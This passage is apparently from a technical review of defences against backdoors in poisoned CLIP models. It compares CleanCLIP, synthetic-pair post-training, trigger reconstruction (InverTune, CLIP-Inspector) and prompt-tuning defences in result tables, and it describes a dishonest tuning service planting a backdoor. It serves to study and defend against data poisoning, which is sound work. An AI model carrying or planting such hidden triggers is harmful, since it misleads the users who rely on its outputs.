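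The theory also implies that a useful ability missing from the post-training data may survive if its features are isolated. The greater danger is data that use the same features for a different purpose, as the taxis and lemons did with yellow.

### Other captions, and more of them

Bansal and colleagues tested CleanCLIP with different post-training data on their poisoned ResNet-50 models. Instead of clean pairs from Conceptual Captions, they used 100,000 pairs from COCO or from SBU Captions, a collection of photographs with captions by the people who posted them. Each cell gives zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet and then the attack success rate, in per cent:

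| Attack | Undefended | CleanCLIP with COCO | CleanCLIP with SBU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 19.1 / 99.9 | 15.0 / 29.3 | 15.1 / 2.5 |
| Blended | 18.3 / 99.5 | 14.9 / 0.0 | 15.0 / 19.7 |
| WaNet | 18.8 / 99.2 | 15.4 / 3.8 | 15.3 / 5.4 |
| Label-consistent | 19.3 / 83.6 | 15.0 / 6.0 | 15.1 / 0.04 |

COCO did better against Blended and WaNet, while SBU did better against the two patch triggers, so neither source is better overall. Nobody has explained this pattern, and some of it could be chance because each result comes from a single run. A tester who had tried only BadNet would have chosen SBU and missed its weaker results against Blended and WaNet.

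Accuracy fell by almost four points on average with both sources. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the difference between these datasets and Conceptual Captions, but they also raised the learning rate from 0.00001 to 0.0005 and gave the single-encoder loss eight times its usual weight. The results suggest that these settings were responsible, since all eight cleaned models score between 14.9% and 15.4% even though the two datasets are quite different. The learning rate is the more likely cause, because raising the loss weight to 8 had hardly affected accuracy in a separate test. Running CleanCLIP on Conceptual Captions with the new settings would have shown how much of the drop was due to the data.

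A fiftyfold increase in the learning rate would probably harm a strong checkpoint much more than these models. They were trained on only 3 million pairs, at the same initial rate of 0.0005, and had much less to forget than a model trained on 400 million.

#### More pairs or more steps

In another experiment, Bansal and colleagues kept to Conceptual Captions and varied the number of clean pairs. These are the attack success rates after CleanCLIP, in per cent:

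| Attack | 10,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 53.0 | 50.3 | 10.5 |
| Label-consistent | 27.5 | 20.3 | 11.1 |
| Blended | 5.9 | 1.7 | 7.2 |
| WaNet | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.1 |

Accuracy stayed between 18% and 19% throughout. The amount of data mattered for the two patch triggers but made little difference for the two that cover the whole image. For BadNet, nearly all the improvement came between 50,000 and 100,000 pairs, so a defender who compared only 10,000 and 50,000 would have concluded that more data did not help.

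The benefit may come from longer training rather than the extra pairs. CleanCLIP normally runs for ten epochs with 64 pairs per batch, or about 1,600 steps for 10,000 pairs and 15,600 for 100,000. In the two-feature model, a weakly activated trigger fades as the number of steps grows, even if the pictures repeat. Training on the 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs would distinguish the two explanations, which matters to a defender with little clean data.

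### Labelled images

A defender with labelled images can fine-tune the image encoder as an ordinary classifier, without captions. Bansal and colleagues did this with three amounts of ImageNet data, at a learning rate of 0.0001. With 5,000 images, average accuracy over the four attacks was 12.7%. It rose to 21.9% with 10,000 images and 41% with 50,000. The attack success rate was zero in every case except the label-consistent attack with 50,000 images, where it was 0.17%.

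Under the two-feature model, the backdoor should have survived, because none of these images contained the trigger. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the encoder forgot much of what it had learned in pre-training, even with the smallest dataset. The 12.7% accuracy supports this, since the same models had scored 19% zero-shot. The smallest run may also have been too short. Ten epochs on 5,000 images is only about 780 steps, and the learning rate was still rising to its full value for the first 500.

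The 41% was measured after training on ImageNet labels and the 19% without it, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. A fairer comparison for the 41% is a linear probe on the frozen BadNet encoder, which reached about 40%. Fine-tuning the encoder therefore added almost nothing to accuracy, though it did remove a backdoor that remained with the linear probe.

Bansal and colleagues didn't test the fine-tuned encoders on any other dataset. They also trained them without the text encoder, so nothing kept the image vectors close to the right descriptions. Someone who only needs an ImageNet classifier might accept that. But the experiment leaves out the most important measurement for anyone who wants to keep using the model zero-shot. The collapse of a CLIP model fine-tuned on nine CIFAR-10 classes is a reason to expect a bad result.

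### Synthetic pairs

It is hard to guarantee that captioned photographs are clean, so Singh and colleagues also tried Perturb and Recover with pairs from SynthCLIP, whose images come from a text-to-image model. They kept the threshold and training parameters the same, so this comparison isolates the effect of the data much better than the one with COCO and SBU. The table shows results for ViT-B/32, in per cent.

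| Trigger | Post-training data | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet attack success | COCO retrieval | COCO attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped patch | 250,000 real pairs | 54.4 | 50.1 | 69.5 | 53.5 |
| | 250,000 synthetic | 50.0 | 15.9 | 71.0 | 22.6 |
| | 500,000 synthetic | 48.0 | 3.7 | 69.4 | 8.8 |
| Text | 250,000 real pairs | 56.1 | 37.3 | 70.2 | 45.4 |
| | 250,000 synthetic | 49.5 | 5.9 | 70.2 | 15.1 |
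| | 500,000 synthetic | 49.3 | 5.2 | 70.2 | 11.0 |

With the same number of pairs, synthetic data removed far more of both backdoors but lowered ImageNet accuracy by a further 4.4 and 6.6 points. Retrieval on COCO did not get worse, and it improved for the striped patch. Singh and colleagues suggest that SynthCLIP's captions describe their pictures better than those in Conceptual Captions do. Testing on ImageNet or COCO alone would have given a misleading view of how much the synthetic data harmed the model's performance.

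On this encoder, the synthetic pairs seem to have an advantage, at least for retrieval, that doesn't come only from moving the model further from its starting point. Moving it further lowers accuracy and attack success together, and a larger threshold does this with real pairs, which allows a comparison. With real pairs and a threshold of 2.3, the striped patch still worked on 40.6% of images, and COCO retrieval fell to 65.0%, six points below the result with 250,000 synthetic pairs. The advantage disappears on ResNet-50, where real and synthetic pairs gave similar trade-offs between accuracy and attack success, with slightly lower accuracy for the synthetic pairs.

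These results cover two datasets of ordinary photographs. Generated pictures are usually sharp and well lit, so they may do even less than web photographs to preserve a model's ability to recognise blurred images or traffic signs. The defender also has to trust the image generator, which learned from web data too.

### Adding a reconstructed trigger to the data

A defender can add an approximate trigger to the clean pictures they already have instead of looking for better ones. In the two-feature model, suppose a reconstructed trigger sets $x_2$ to 0.8, and the defender adds this pattern to pictures of other things and trains on them with their correct labels. The true trigger then stops working after 21 steps instead of 1,400.

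Sun and colleagues can use a small, arbitrary set of clean images for InverTune because the pattern provides the signal against the backdoor, whatever the images show. The choice of images still matters for accuracy, because InverTune preserves the match between images and text only on the images it trains with.

*CLIP-Inspector* (Jindal, Anand and colleagues, 2026) separates the two uses of data more clearly. Its method finds a backdoor with unlabelled images from an unrelated source and needs labelled images only to repair the model. The paper studies prompt tuning, in which a company sends its images to an outside service that adapts CLIP to them. The service keeps both encoders frozen and trains a small network that turns each image's vector into a few extra text vectors. These replace words such as "a photo of a" in the class descriptions. A dishonest service can plant a backdoor in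 this network.

To look for a backdoor, CLIP-Inspector uses 1,000 unlabelled pictures from the public dataset Open Images and up to 50 possible target classes. For each class, it searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign all the pictures to that class. A class is suspicious if the search is unusually easy and the pattern unusually effective. The method classified 47 of 50 models correctly and identified the right target class in 37 of the 40 that had a backdoor. One of its three errors was a false alarm on a clean aircraft model. The test included only ten clean models, so the false-alarm rate is very uncertain.

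Pictures from the model's own task were hardly better than unrelated ones. In the supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), the reconstructed triggers worked on 98.6% of images with the former and 95.3% with the latter. (These figures are for an attack on prompt tuning that is also called BadCLIP but has nothing to do with the BadCLIP of the earlier tests.)

The number of pictures seemed to matter more, as success fell to 89.2% with 500 pictures and 60% with 100. Jindal and colleagues therefore recommend at least 1,000. But the search goes through the pictures only once, in batches of 32, so fewer pictures also mean fewer steps. They also tried 1,000 pictures in batches of 64, which takes as many steps as 500 pictures in batches of 32, and success was almost the same, at 88.5%. So 100 pictures might be enough if the search went through them ten times.

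For the repair, Jindal and colleagues fine-tuned the small network on labelled images from the task, with and without various patterns. Before the repair, the average attack success rate over five attacks and ten datasets was 84.4%. Afterwards it was as follows, in per cent:

| Fine-tuning images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Clean | 64.6 |
| With random noise | 52.7 |
| With a pattern reconstructed for the wrong class | 47.0 |
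| With the pattern reconstructed for the target | 6.1 |

Even the 64.6% average overstates how much clean images helped, because most of the drop comes from one weak attack, SIBA, which changes about 3% of the pixels. For the other four attacks, clean fine-tuning lowered the average only from 88.9% to 78.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from the pattern for the right class, and average accuracy stayed at about 81%.

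### A few labelled examples per class

Kong and colleagues also leave the encoders unchanged, but they use prompt tuning as the defence. Their method learns a separate set of text vectors for each class from 1 to 16 labelled images per class. To imitate the unknown trigger, it alters each image during training so that the model mistakes it for another class, and adjusts the class descriptions until they no longer match the altered images.

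On ResNet-50, this reduced the average success rate of seven attacks to 0.39%, with an average ImageNet accuracy of 58.9%. The success rate of Liang and colleagues' BadCLIP fell from 98.8% to 0.5%, and accuracy rose slightly. Few methods do as well on both measures, but the training and test images come from the same 1,000 classes, and training used 16,000 labelled images, sixteen per class.

Only the descriptions change, so the backdoor stays in the image encoder and could still affect a linear probe or a user who returns to the plain template. The learned descriptions also exist only for the classes in the training set. Kong and colleagues tested variants of ImageNet, which contain other kinds of pictures but no new classes.

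The supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* gives an idea of what happens with new classes under the other kind of prompt tuning, where a small network produces the text vectors and can do so for any class name. Jindal and colleagues tuned each model on some of a dataset's classes and tested it on those and on the rest. These are the accuracies of models without a backdoor, in per cent:

| Dataset | Classes seen in tuning | Unseen classes | Gap |
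|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 91.1 | 47.5 | 43.6 |
| DTD | 75.6 | 50.5 | 25.1 |
| Flowers-102 | 94.3 | 73.6 | 20.7 |
| UCF101 (human actions) | 84.1 | 73.6 | 10.4 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 69.4 | 6.7 |
| FGVC Aircraft | 37.2 | 32.0 | 5.2 |
| Caltech-101 | 98.2 | 93.1 | 5.1 |
| SUN397 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 3.9 |
| Food-101 | 90.3 | 90.9 | −0.7 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 95.7 | 96.7 | −1.0 |

The accuracy gap between seen and unseen classes averages 11.9 points. Part of it comes from the model's gains on the seen classes, and the unseen classes may have been harder even before tuning, so the gap doesn't directly measure how much accuracy tuning removed. Testing the untuned CLIP on the same unseen classes would measure that loss. Backdoors carried over to new classes better than accuracy did. When the dishonest service used the prompt-tuning version of BadCLIP, the trigger worked on 99.0%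 of images from seen classes and 96.7% from unseen ones.

The repair with reconstructed triggers needs the same check. The accuracies that Jindal and colleagues report before this repair match those for seen classes, so the stable 81% is not evidence of how the repair affects accuracy on unseen classes.

### A procedure for choosing

No published comparison covers enough sources, triggers and datasets to recommend one kind of data for every model. A defender can make the choice for a particular model as follows:

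1. **List the abilities to keep.** "Good general accuracy" is too vague. A wildlife group might need to recognise 60 species in dim, blurred pictures from camera traps, and to search its archive with sentences such as "two foxes near a fence".
2. **Check whether the data cover them.** Count how often each species appears in the captions, and look at a few hundred pictures for blur, darkness and unusual angles. Frequent words aren't enough if all the foxes are in sharp daylight portraits.
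3. **Fill the gaps from a source the attacker is unlikely to control.** The group could add its own labelled pictures, with captions that describe the whole scene. It could also mix in some general image-text pairs so that the new data don't become too narrow. Feng and colleagues found that mixing 1% general web text into the music stage reduced later forgetting in their small models, though the effect was weaker in the larger ones. Nobody has published the equivalent test for backdoored CLIP models.
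4. **Hold out datasets that differ from the post-training data.** After training on sharp web photographs, CIFAR-100 and traffic signs are more informative than another set of web photographs. At least one of these datasets should play no part in choosing the settings.
5. **Compare two sources at equal settings.** Use the same starting model, number of pairs, number of steps, batch size, learning rate and loss weights. Test at least one patch trigger and one that covers the whole image, since COCO and SBU ranked differently on the two.

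The comparison in the last step should include two or three learning rates, because one data source can look safer than another only because it moves the model further at the same rate. Suppose that at the lowest rate, source A gives 55% accuracy and a 20% attack success rate, while source B gives 51% and 5%. If A also reaches 51% and 5% at a higher rate, the two are equally good on that dataset, and the held-out datasets can then be used to choose between them.
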